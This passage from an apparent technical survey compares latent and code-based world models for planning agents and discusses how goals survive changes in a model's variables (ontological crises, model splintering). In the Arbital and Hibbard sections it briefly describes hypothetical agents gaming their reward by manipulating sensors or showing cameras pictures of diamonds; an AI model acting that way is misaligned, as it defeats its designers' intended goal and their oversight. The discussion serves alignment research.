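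In 2026 the most active descendants of this approach are the TD-MPC systems for continuous control, which *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) classes with MuZero. TD-MPC2 also trains its model to predict future latent states. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its successor, Newt, as training one model on hundreds of tasks, with the task description given in words. More tasks mean more value functions for the model to match, so by Grimm and colleagues' argument its latent state should have to retain more information, but only information that affects at least one of the tasks.

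### Predicting the next latent state

A joint-embedding model compares its forecast with the encoder's own output for the next image, so it needs neither a decoder nor rewards. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train one with two terms:

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state ẑ′ and the encoder's z′. On its own, it has a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the prediction error is zero. The second term prevents this by projecting a batch of latent states Z onto random directions and measuring how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve. That distance is large when all the states are identical. Other systems avoid collapse by using a frozen encoder pretrained on images.

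A person supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the planner searches for actions whose final predicted state is closest to that latent state. If two goal pictures differ only in a feature that the encoder drops, the planner treats them as the same goal.

The second term ensures that latent states vary, but they may not track the information a controller needs. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, isolated this problem in 12 × 12 pixel images. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner took one of two values at random at every step, over a background that moved in a regular pattern. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. Pendharkar trained identical encoders on different objectives, then tried to read the patch's value from each latent state with a simple classifier, where guessing would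 be right 50% of the time.

| Training objective | Patch value read correctly |
|---|---|
| Next latent state | 51% |
| Next latent state, given the agent's action | 52% |
| Next latent state, plus reward | 100% |
| Image reconstruction | 100% |

Increasing the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only to 56%. Adding rewards on 2% of the recorded steps raised accuracy to 77%, and adding them on 5% raised it to 100%. Reconstruction kept the patch in every test, but it also kept patches that had no effect on reward. The patch filled 6% of the image, far more than the tiny objects that caused problems for DreamerV3.

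Pendharkar thinks the agent drops the patch because the objective does not reward storing something unpredictable. In a similar environment, latent prediction kept the patch when its value never changed. But the explanation looks incomplete. In another test, the agent's actions determined the patch, and the version that received those actions had the information to predict the patch but still dropped it. The experiments are small, with three training runs per condition, and Pendharkar does not claim that large pretrained video models fail this way.

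*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues more generally that lower prediction error need not mean better control. The error is an average over recorded data, while a planner's success depends on the states its own plans lead to.

### Why learned variables have no fixed names

All three objectives judge the latent state by the predictions it supports, and many different sets of variables support the same predictions. Suppose a robot is 3 metres along a corridor with a battery charge of 7 out of 10, and driving one metre uses one unit of charge. A designer would describe it with position p = 3 and battery b = 7. Training could equally produce

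u = p + b = 10 and v = p − b = −4.

The learned variables u and v preserve the position p and the charge b, because p = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. After the robot drives one metre, the designer's model predicts p = 4 and b = 6. In the learned variables, u stays at 10 and v rises to −2, which describes the same position and charge.

The same holds for any reversible change of variables T. If a model stores T(z) instead of z, converts back to z before applying the old dynamics and heads, and applies T to the next state, all its predictions stay the same. Prediction accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of variables.

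A rule about the battery still has an equivalent in the new variables, but somebody has to find it. "Battery above 2" becomes (u − v)/2 > 2. If a designer applied the old rule to v instead, the robot with a charge of 7 would fail the check, since v = −4, and a robot at 9 metres with a charge of 1 would pass, since v = 8. Retraining the model from a different random start can mix the variables differently, so even the correct formula may stop working.

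Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this ambiguity makes it impossible to recover the world's separate factors from observations alone, a task called unsupervised disentanglement. Suppose independent factors z generate the data. For infinitely many reversible functions g, g(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of g(z) depends on every component of z. A learner that has only the observations cannot determine whether z or g(z) produced them.

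In the simplest case, x and y are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. Apart from the scale, this is the change from p and b to u and v. LeWorldModel's training objective has this symmetry. Rotating all the model's latent states leaves the distances between them unchanged, and the bell-curve test uses random directions, so on average the loss is the same for every rotation. The network's design may still favour some directions in practice.

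The theorem does not rule out methods that add something to the observations, such as an assumption about what good variables look like. A method might assume, for example, that each action changes as few variables as possible. This narrows the choice, but not always to the variables people use. In the corridor, driving changes both position (p) and battery charge (b), and recharging changes b. If the model instead uses p and position plus charge (u), driving changes only p and recharging changes only u. A method that prefers fewer changes would therefore choose p and u, which leaves the battery without its own variable.

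Interventions give more direct evidence. If someone raises the charge from 7 to 9 while the robot stands still, u goes from 10 to 12 and v from −4 to −6, so u + v stays the same and must depend on position alone. If someone pushes the robot without using the battery, u − v stays the same and must depend on charge alone. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) mentions CITRIS, a method that uses interventions over time to identify causal factors. Someone still has to record that the first intervention was to the battery, or the variable will have no name.

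Labels directly identify what the learned variables represent. If battery charge is a weighted sum of u and v, two moments with known charge are enough to find the weights, as long as the two pairs of values are not multiples of each other. Deep encoders can mix variables in much more complicated ways, so recovering the charge takes more labels or further assumptions. Theorems about translating between models give the conditions under which such a translation exists.

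The dynamics are ambiguous in a similar way. Kim points out that a model that learns only by watching can pick up correlations without learning what a different action would have caused. If every recorded robot slowed down before wet tiles, the recordings do not show what happens to a robot that doesn't slow down.

### The smallest state that is enough for a reward

For a fixed reward, bisimulation defines precisely how much a latent state can leave out. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Software can find these groups by first putting states together when their rewards match for every action, then splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, until no group splits. Merging each final group into one state does not reduce the reward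 the agent can achieve, which corresponds to ε = 0 in Abel and colleagues' bound.

Exact matches are rare with camera images, so researchers use a distance instead. One version is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

where R is the expected reward, and W is the distance between the two distributions of next states, measured with d itself. Pendharkar credits such distances to Norm Ferns and colleagues in 2004. In 2020 Amy Zhang and colleagues trained encoders so that distances between latent states matched them, which made their agents less sensitive to irrelevant visual detail. In Pendharkar's experiment, the two values of the patch are one full unit of reward apart by this measure, yet the model trained on latent prediction alone barely separated them.

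Bisimulation is ideal only for the reward used to define it. For the delivery robot, a wet and a dry floor are 25 minutes apart, because the expected time for the short route differs by that much. If a person is standing in the corridor and bumping into them delays the robot by 3 seconds, the corridor with the person and the empty one are only 0.05 minutes apart, because the reward includes the delay but not the person's injury. The wet floor therefore counts 500 times as much as the person, and an encoder with limited capacity can merge the two corridors with almost no loss of reward. If bumping into someone causes no delay, even exact bisimulation can merge them.

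This is an example of the gap Wang and colleagues describe between what the task needs and what safety needs. In their general form, a world model predicts a safety cost as well as the reward. If collisions have a cost, a corridor with a person in it is no longer equivalent to an empty one, and the latent state must distinguish them to predict the cost correctly. But training needs recorded examples of the cost, so someone must first decide that collisions count and have a way to detect them. The list of costs is a small vocabulary that people write, and it can omit a hazard just as the delivery robot's original three variables did.

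Alternatively, an agent can keep more information than any one reward requires. Kim restates the standard result that an agent with an exact belief and knowledge of the dynamics can plan for any reward that depends on the environment's state, which would include a safety rule written after training. An exact belief is the correct probability of every possible state given everything the agent has observed. Recurrent models like Dreamer only approximate such a belief, and if the latent state has dropped information about a person, changing the reward cannot restore it.

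## What fixed and learned models can do

Board games have the longest record of hand-written knowledge competing with learned knowledge. Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s scored positions using features Samuel had chosen, and learned only how much weight to give each one. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used about 8,000 features designed by its engineers. AlphaZero learned its own features by playing against itself, and in 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. Stockfish's developers have since replaced their hand-written scoring with a neural network. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued from such cases that building in human knowledge helps at first, but search and learning overtake it because they improve with more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

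These chess features score positions but don't predict what a move will do. AlphaZero still planned with the written rules of chess, and MuZero, which learned its own model, only matched it. An exact written model was therefore no disadvantage in chess, but writing one takes a great deal of work where no rulebook exists. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down everyday common sense in logic. By 2017 it held about 25 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. Language models trained on ordinary text have since overtaken Cyc at the general reasoning Lenat wanted it to do.

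Language models can now write world models too, which reduces the effort so much that older comparisons are a poor guide to what is needed today.

### How a language model writes a simulator

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, produced simulators of board and card games in five steps:

1. The agent plays a few games at random and records the states, legal moves and rewards.
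2. A language model reads these records and the rules in English, then writes a Python program. The program has functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, the reward and the end of the game.
3. Software turns every recorded move into a test: given this state and this move, does the program return the recorded next state?
4. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and rewrites the program. The software keeps several drafts and favours those that pass many tests or have had few repairs.
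5. Once every test passes, or the budget of calls to the language model runs out, a planner searches the program. It simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and concentrates on the promising ones.

Card games need one more function, which guesses the hidden cards in a way that fits everything the player has seen.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model, to write the programs. Gemini also played against the agent that used these programs as simulators, choosing its own moves directly. Both players had the rules and five recorded games. The agent with the simulator did at least as well as Gemini in nine of ten games, including three of the four that the researchers had invented so that no copy of the code could be in the training data. In all five games without hidden information, the program was correct, and the agent played about as well as one that planned with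 the true rules.

Gin rummy was the weak case, with the program still predicting fewer than 80% of held-out moves correctly after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which has several stages with special cases at each. The agent still won, mostly because its opponent kept forfeiting. In a harder version, the recorded games left out the opponents' cards, so the tests could check only whether the program's guesses reproduced what the player had seen. For gin rummy, they did so less than 10% of the time.

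Games suit this method unusually well because a rulebook already names the variables, so the language model seldom has to find them before translating them into code.

### Accurate predictions and lost games

A program that models a game can pass every test and still cause the planner using it to lose. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a small war game in which the side with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players and about half of those between competent ones. Aguilar Martín left it out of the rules given to the language model. When no sampled game ended in a tiebreak, the resulting program scored 100% on its tests and was also right about more than 98% of the states that the planner went on to visit.

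Aguilar Martín measured the damage by playing 4,800 games with a hand-built copy of the incomplete program. It won 40.4% of the time, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% in an equal match. Programs written by the language model itself lost at least as much.

Random games mostly visit common, early positions, while a planner steers towards the positions that decide the result. Transition accuracy counts an error in either place equally. Aguilar Martín expresses the risk as

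expected harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. With r at 2.5%, five games miss the rule 88% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes 119 games, and for a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games it takes about 3,000. Lehrach and colleagues used only five recorded games, so their language model depended on having a complete rulebook.

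Two sizes of GPT-5.4 failed to infer the tiebreak rule even when Aguilar Martín gave them examples of it, including some chosen for the purpose. Both only translated the rules they already had into code. Changing the tests worked better. In a second game, built so that a wrong guess about hidden information is fatal, a faulty program passed tests on 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing just one of those games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

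Learned models have the same weakness. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, examined a planner that used LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding model from Maes and colleagues, to search for a way to push a block into place. In one run the planner found actions that the model rated closer to the goal than an expert's own, while the largest of those actions reached 2.3 times the size of the expert's. The harder a planner searches, the more likely it is to find actions that the model wrongly rates as good. Language models that predict web pages can make errors that are harder to notice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe predictions that match the real page almost perfectly but omit the one product the agent was looking for.

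Good results don't imply good predictions either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks and found no correlation between its reward on a task and the accuracy of its predictions 30 steps ahead. Reward and value estimates can make up for poor predictions, but a safety filter that relies on the dynamics alone doesn't use them.

### Code and latent models on the same four tasks

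*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) compares code models with latent ones on four simulated tasks: moving a point through a doorway (Two-room), reaching with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), picking up and placing a cube (Cube), and pushing a T-shaped block into position (PushT). The system converts each image into a list of objects with positions and angles. A language model then proposes six programs that assume different physics, and an optimiser fits up to 12 constants in each. The system keeps the program with the lowest error on held-out recordings. The language model later revises the program to improve it, using contact solvers it has written and tested, and shapes and joint limits that software extracted from the recordings.

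| Model | Fitted on / plans from | Two-room | Reacher | Cube | PushT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (latent) | Images / images | 87 | 86 | 74 | 96 | 85.8 |
| DINO-WM (latent, pretrained encoder) | Images / images | 100 | 79 | 86 | 74 | 84.8 |
| Best earlier code method on each task | True state / true state | 96.0 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 23.2 | 62.4 |
| VisualPatchWorld before revision | True state / true state | 94.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
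| VisualPatchWorld after revision | True state / true state | 94.4 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| VisualPatchWorld after revision | Images / images | 94.8 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| The simulator itself | True state / true state | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

(Success rates in percent.)

The rows marked "true state" use exact positions and angles from the simulator, which a physical robot would not have. When both kinds of model work from images, the code model leads LeWorldModel by 1.8 points, which is too little to settle anything. Bai and Xiong copied the latent models' scores from Maes and colleagues, who had used different planners. Their image-based version relied on image processing designed for these scenes and a small network trained in advance to locate the cube. The Cube scores are also weak evidence, since a model that predicts no change scores 69.2% there because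 of a fallback in the planner.

Results for a single latent model vary by more than this lead. Pham and Bera tested LeWorldModel on the same four tasks with its usual planner and got an average of 77.5%, against 85.8% in the table. Their own planner raised the average to 94.8% with the same frozen model. But that planner also uses named variables. A decoder trained on 9,000 labelled examples translates the latent state into quantities describing the scene, and the planner checks those against the goal. The planner also starts its search from actions learned from an expert.

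The failures on Reacher are more informative than the averages because they show that fitting better constants can't repair a program that lacks the right law. The code models had every relevant variable, both joint angles and the position of the fingertip, but the earlier methods all moved the fingertip as though it were a loose point instead of calculating its position from the joints. One language model never produced the law relating the joint angles to the fingertip's position, and it scored 16.4%, the same as predicting no change. After Bai and Xiong had it write out 24 standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics and consult them, it scored 84.4%.

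Two other Reacher programs show the same problem as the missing tiebreak. They had the same law and nearly identical constants, but only one stopped the elbow at its physical limit. The recordings rarely reach that limit, so leaving it out barely changed the measured error. But the omission cut success from about 100% to 83%, because the planner kept choosing angles the arm could not reach.

### What an agent gains from reading the source code

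If a readable model is good enough, an agent might not need to practise. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the real source code of each environment. Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the code, wrote a program to control the agent, and revised it after trial runs. The finished program received the same observations as the reinforcement-learning agents it competed with.

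It beat standard model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a world model, on 15 of 16 tasks, including grid mazes, StarCraft battles and a lunar lander. In a maze with a locked door, it needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach 80% success, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. The 1,789 steps exclude everything GPT-6 Astra had learned beforehand. Its advantage was smaller on a two-legged walking robot, where it took 530,000 steps and the next-fastest method took 633,000, and DreamerV3 ended up walking better.

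The researchers also had Codex write controllers from fixed sets of recordings, with no trial runs. The controllers did very well at mazes and kitchen tasks. On nine sets of recordings of running and hopping robots, they averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method. On tasks for a robotic hand, they scored half as much as plain imitation (17.4 against 34.8).

A separate comparison withheld only the source code. Codex then did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, better on three and equally well on five, and most of the differences were small. It still solved every grid maze. Much of the advantage over reinforcement learning therefore comes from the coding agent rather than the readable model. The source code helped most when experience was limited. On one set of kitchen recordings with few successful examples, it raised the share of runs that completed all four chores from 3%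 to 92%.

This experiment gave Codex a correct model, so it measures how useful such a model is but not how hard one is to build. The code methods in *VisualPatchWorld* had trouble building one.

### Perception, missing variables, search and data

Most head-to-head comparisons change more than one thing at a time, so a gap between two systems' scores can have several causes. Some experiments isolate a single cause.

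Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider isolated the effect of perception by training the same models on true states and on images. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, LeWorldModel's reward was 757 with true states and 151 with images. Images don't show speed directly, so the researchers also supplied the true speeds. Predictions improved greatly, but the reward rose only to 178. They then dropped the images and passed the true state through a reversible scrambling function, which loses no information. LeWorldModel could still solve the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two. Well-chosen variables can therefore make a task much easier, even when another set of variables contains the same information.

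A code model needs perception too, in the labelling functions that fill in its variables. When Bai and Xiong's system ran the same programs with cruder image processing, its score fell from 100% to 55% on Reacher because it confused the two ways the elbow could bend, and from 81% to 50% on Cube because it assumed the block stayed at one height.

Missing variables do the most damage in scenes with many hidden conditions. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models write simulators of four Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze of ladders, ropes and skulls, the game's memory doesn't list where platforms end or how close a skull must be to kill. The researchers supplied some of this information in a separate file describing the layout, objects and controls. Their program then predicted the player's exact position for 48.7% of chosen actions, compared with 0.3%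 for PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs. Learned models also lose variables, as Pendharkar's experiments with the flickering patch showed, but because of the training objective rather than a designer's list.

Searching a world model for a plan can be slow. PoE-World's original planner could not finish an episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* in an hour, so Dong and colleagues had to test PoE-World's predictions with a different planner. Latent models are usually fast to search. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a latent model took less time to plan than an image-generating model that used the same encoder and training data.

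*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example of better search. It trains one small network, with about 17 million parameters, to predict both the next latent state and the recorded actions. To plan, the network generates likely action sequences and adjusts them using its own predictions, whereas LeWorldModel's planner starts from random sequences. On ten simulated tasks it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, and in speed tests it planned 32 times as fast. On a tool-hanging task, success rose from 35% to 95%. Distant goals remain difficult. When goals were 100 steps away, success averaged 46% over four tasks, compared with 11% for LeWorldModel. *LeWAM* changes the training as well as the planner, so search doesn't account for the whole improvement.

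Learned models need more data in more open environments. Li and colleagues report that language models trained to simulate closed text games stop improving after about 20,000 recorded runs. Models of a simulated shopping site were still improving at 70,000 runs, and models of a tool-use environment at 160,000. Bai and Xiong fitted their programs to 40 to 51 episodes per task. A program needs so few because the language model has already supplied the form of the law, so the data is needed only to estimate a few constants.

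### Where named variables help and where they fall short

Named variables work best when the rules are exact and examples are scarce. Li and colleagues similarly recommend writing the simulator in code when the dynamics are fixed and can be coded, as with games, software tools and simple interfaces. They recommend using a language model as the simulator when the dynamics depend on broad knowledge of the world.

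Programs can also be easy to reuse. When Zhang and colleagues changed how much of a maze the agent could see, Codex's controllers mostly stopped working, but one edit, without new practice, brought their success rate back to between 99% and 100%. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, train or adapt a separate network for every task. Editing doesn't always work. In one StarCraft battle with a shorter range of vision, the original controller won 4% of games and the edited one won 2%, while conventional reinforcement learning, retrained for the new range, won 95%.

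Contact between objects is much harder to write down. Before revision, no code method in Bai and Xiong's comparison exceeded 24% success on PushT, and many of those successes were runs in which the block started in the right place. Ready-made physics solvers help only if the recordings contain the events they describe. When Bai and Xiong added solvers for walls and for grasping, average success fell. Only 21 of 892 recorded moves in Two-room touched a wall, so the fitted wall ended up in the wrong place.

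Learned models handle contact better in simulation, but real objects were hard for every method tested. Fu and colleagues tried three tasks on a physical robot, running their network's actions directly without planning. The network succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method, and 26 for π0.5, a large model pretrained on robot data.

None of these comparisons includes a fluid or a person, and the case against a short written vocabulary is probably strongest for those two. Engineers simulate a spill with pressures and velocities at thousands or millions of points, and a robot's camera can't measure them. A designer could write down the position and walking speed of the person in the delivery robot's corridor, but whether that person is about to step aside depends on what they have noticed and what they want. Li and colleagues sorted the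 models in their survey by subject and form, and they list none written as code under social behaviour.

### The case for latent models and the case for programs

The leading general agents of 2026 run on learned representations. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are built on large language models whose internal variables come from training, and no agent with a designer-written vocabulary can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks. Even the readable controllers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from such a model, whose learned variables determined which named variables the controllers contained.

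Yann LeCun set out the case for latent world models in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Animals and people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it, without labels. Much of what they see is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun therefore proposed joint-embedding models, which can leave out details that they can't predict. Results on PushT support this view. LeWorldModel reached 96% on the task from images, without anyone writing down how a block responds to a push, and no image-based code model has matched that.

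Supporters of readable programs want to be able to find and fix the cause of a failure. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that latent models make fast predictions with little compute but are harder to audit. In Bai and Xiong's work on PushT, for example, the first contact solver passed seven physics tests, but planning with it succeeded only 53% of the time. They inspected the code and found that it rotated the block about the wrong point and ignored some pushes. They added a test for each mistake, the language model repaired the solver, and success rose to 83%. Adding a fitted model of how the pusher moves raised success to 92%, compared with 96% for a program written by hand.

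## What happens to a goal when the model's variables change

Bai and Xiong's language model could rewrite its contact solver without changing the task's goal, because every version of the solver described the block by the same position and angle. If an agent replaces those variables, a goal written in the old variables no longer applies.

A utility function U assigns a real number to every state in a model's set of states, O₀. For the delivery robot, U could be a table with one entry for each of its 400 states. If the robot switches to a learned model whose states are vectors of 32 numbers, the table has no entry for any of them, and the robot cannot rank its plans until someone supplies a translation between the two sets of states.

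In software, this failure can occur without raising an error, because a rule applied to the wrong learned variable still returns an answer. For example, the old battery rule returned a pass for a robot in the corridor whose battery was nearly flat.

### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named the problem and proposed a way to translate the goal. In one example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. A quantum model may not have atoms as basic objects, which would leave the agent without a definition of temperature. De Blanc notes that an agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But designers care about the world, not the readings,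 and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its sensors.

The method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) A computer search finds both maps as follows:

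1. It translates a new state into the old model with φ, applies an action there, and translates the result back with ψ.
2. It measures how far this prediction is from the new model's own.
3. It repeats the test in the opposite direction, using the new model to predict the old one.
4. It compares the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
5. It adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total mismatch.

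Written out, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the total is

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the result of applying that map to a goal de Blanc didn't try, standing in the third of the original four cells.

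| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, as most people would expect, because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models. The other goal is harder because "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same cell in the old corridor but are cells 3 and 4 in the new one. Cell 4 is the better match under the map, but neither model shows which cell the designer meant.

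De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it would take too much computation for large models. The method does not cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors have changed. De Blanc also raises, but does not solve, an alternative problem in which the agent has a single model with values for only some of its states and must extend those values sensibly to the rest.

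### What diamonds are made of, and where the model keeps them

A thought experiment about diamonds separates two difficulties that the corridor example combines. *Ontology identification problem*, from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems to be exactly defined as carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms.

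The designers might be wrong about what the world is made of, a problem Arbital calls the unknown substrate. They could define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks. Or they might know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model, a problem Arbital calls the unknown representation.

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has the second difficulty. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. One of those programs might contain a perfect simulation of every atom nearby, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it. The designers could reward AIXI for camera images of diamonds, but it could then earn the reward by showing the camera pictures of diamonds.

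Arbital then describes a variant that can only consider universes made of classical atoms, in a format the designers chose. Diamonds are easy to find in this format because carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and a short program can count those bound to four others. But the real world is quantum-mechanical, and the agent has to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest permitted explanation is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do to our universe.

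Not knowing how an agent will represent the objects in its goal is the more pressing problem. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. A learned world model can also change its representation every time someone retrains it.

A commenter on the article objects that the puzzle arises only because the toy example defines the goal by hand in the agent's own variables, which nobody would do with a real goal. The commenter argues that an agent would learn what "diamond" means from examples or language, and could relearn it by the same process under new physics. This is a good reason not to write goals the way the example does, but the objection assumes that the relearned concept applies to the same things as the old one, which is true only under certain conditions.

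### Describing the goal and matching it later

Hibbard proposed writing the goal as a description and attaching it to the model after training. In Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model from its observations and actions, and then searches the model for structures that fit the description. The description could be text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. Since the agent is usually unsure which state it is in, its utility is an average over the possible histories z of the model's hidden states:

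u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where h is the agent's history of observations and actions, q is the learned model, and u_q is the utility function after the match.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent can see two of them. The third repeats the value that one of the visible variables had a moment earlier. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned the model, exactly one variable fits that description, so the goal refers to that variable.

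The agent can also overwrite its own sensor readings. An agent rewarded for its readings would have a reason to do so, which is the problem Hibbard set out to solve. This agent would do worse if it overwrote them, because it needs true readings to work out the hidden variable. At each step without them, there is a 1% chance that the sequence will change without the agent detecting it.

Hibbard assumes that an algorithm exists for matching descriptions to a complicated model, but does not explain how it would work. If nothing fits a description, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match emerges. The diamond maximizer would face both problems. A description that mentions atoms might match nothing in a quantum model. A set of photographs would still match diamonds after the change in physics, because diamonds look the same under either theory, but it would also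 match cut glass. The proposal lets designers state the goal before they know the representation, but they still have to find the representation.

Hibbard also separates cases by how much the designers know about the environment in advance. They can write the model and the goal together if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but they cannot write a model-based goal if they know nothing about it. The physical world lies between these cases, so the quality of a goal there depends on how accurate the designers' assumptions are about what the agent will find.

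### Noticing that a goal has split

Stuart Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when a concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. *Model splintering formalism* defines a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E in which it applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A refined model covers everything the old one did and improves on it, usually by adding features. A function q maps each description in the refined model to one in the old model by dropping the extra detail.

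A reward R* in the refined model is a faithful version of the old reward R if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. Usually many different rewards pass this test. They agree on familiar situations and can disagree on new ones. When several of the simple, natural candidates disagree, the reward has splintered. Armstrong suggests that an agent should then become more cautious or ask a person.

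Suppose the diamond maximizer starts with a model that contains chemical elements and later learns about protons and neutrons. It could now count any atom with six protons as carbon, or only those that also have six neutrons. Natural carbon is about 99% carbon-12, which has six of each, so the two rules give nearly the same total for any natural diamond. But in a diamond grown entirely from carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, every atom counts under the first rule and none under the second. A cautious agent could stick to carbon-12, which satisfies both rules, and ask whether other isotopes count. Arbital uses carbon-14 to make the related point that deciding such cases depends partly on what one values, which physics cannot settle.

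This is useful when the substrate is unknown, because the agent can detect when a discovery has made its goal ambiguous. It helps less when the representation is unknown, because computing q requires already knowing which parts of the refined model correspond to carbon. Armstrong also concedes that parts of the definition are imprecise, such as how simple a candidate must be to count as natural.

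### What stays fixed in a fixed vocabulary

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that these puzzles are several problems of different difficulty that share a name. It puts changes in the level of detail in one broad group and changes of context in another. A fixed vocabulary prevents the agent from changing its model's level of detail, but the context can still change.

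If the delivery robot keeps its three variables, every goal written in them stays defined, and the planner can always compute it. But the variables can still fail to match what they were meant to represent. Suppose a battery reading of 3 meant an hour of driving when the robot was new but might mean only twenty minutes after two years of wear. A rule that lets the robot set out at level 3 will then strand it in a corridor. Or if a cleaner leaves a bucket on the tray, the switch closes, *carrying* becomes true, and the robot is rewarded for delivering the bucket.

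Neither failure produces an error. An agent that refines its model might discover that "carrying" now covers both parcels and buckets, and ask which one matters, but a model with a single true-or-false variable for the tray can't represent the difference. The atoms-only diamond maximizer is an extreme case. Its vocabulary never changes and its formula is always defined, but the formula ends up referring to a universe that doesn't exist.

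### Moving a goal to another robot

If the link between the variables and the world is likely to break, it helps to keep that link in a separate component that engineers can replace. Temporal logic and reward machines both allow this.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). A delivery with a safety rule could be

F(*loaded* ∧ F *at-office*) ∧ G ¬*on-stairs*

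which requires the robot to be loaded at some point, to be at the office at that point or later, and never to be on the stairs. The formula refers only to named propositions. The labelling function connects them to the world, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it formally as a map from each step (the state before, the action and the state after) to the set of propositions that hold.

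A reward machine expresses a goal as a small diagram of stages. The machine for a delivery needs three:

| Current stage | What moves it on | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
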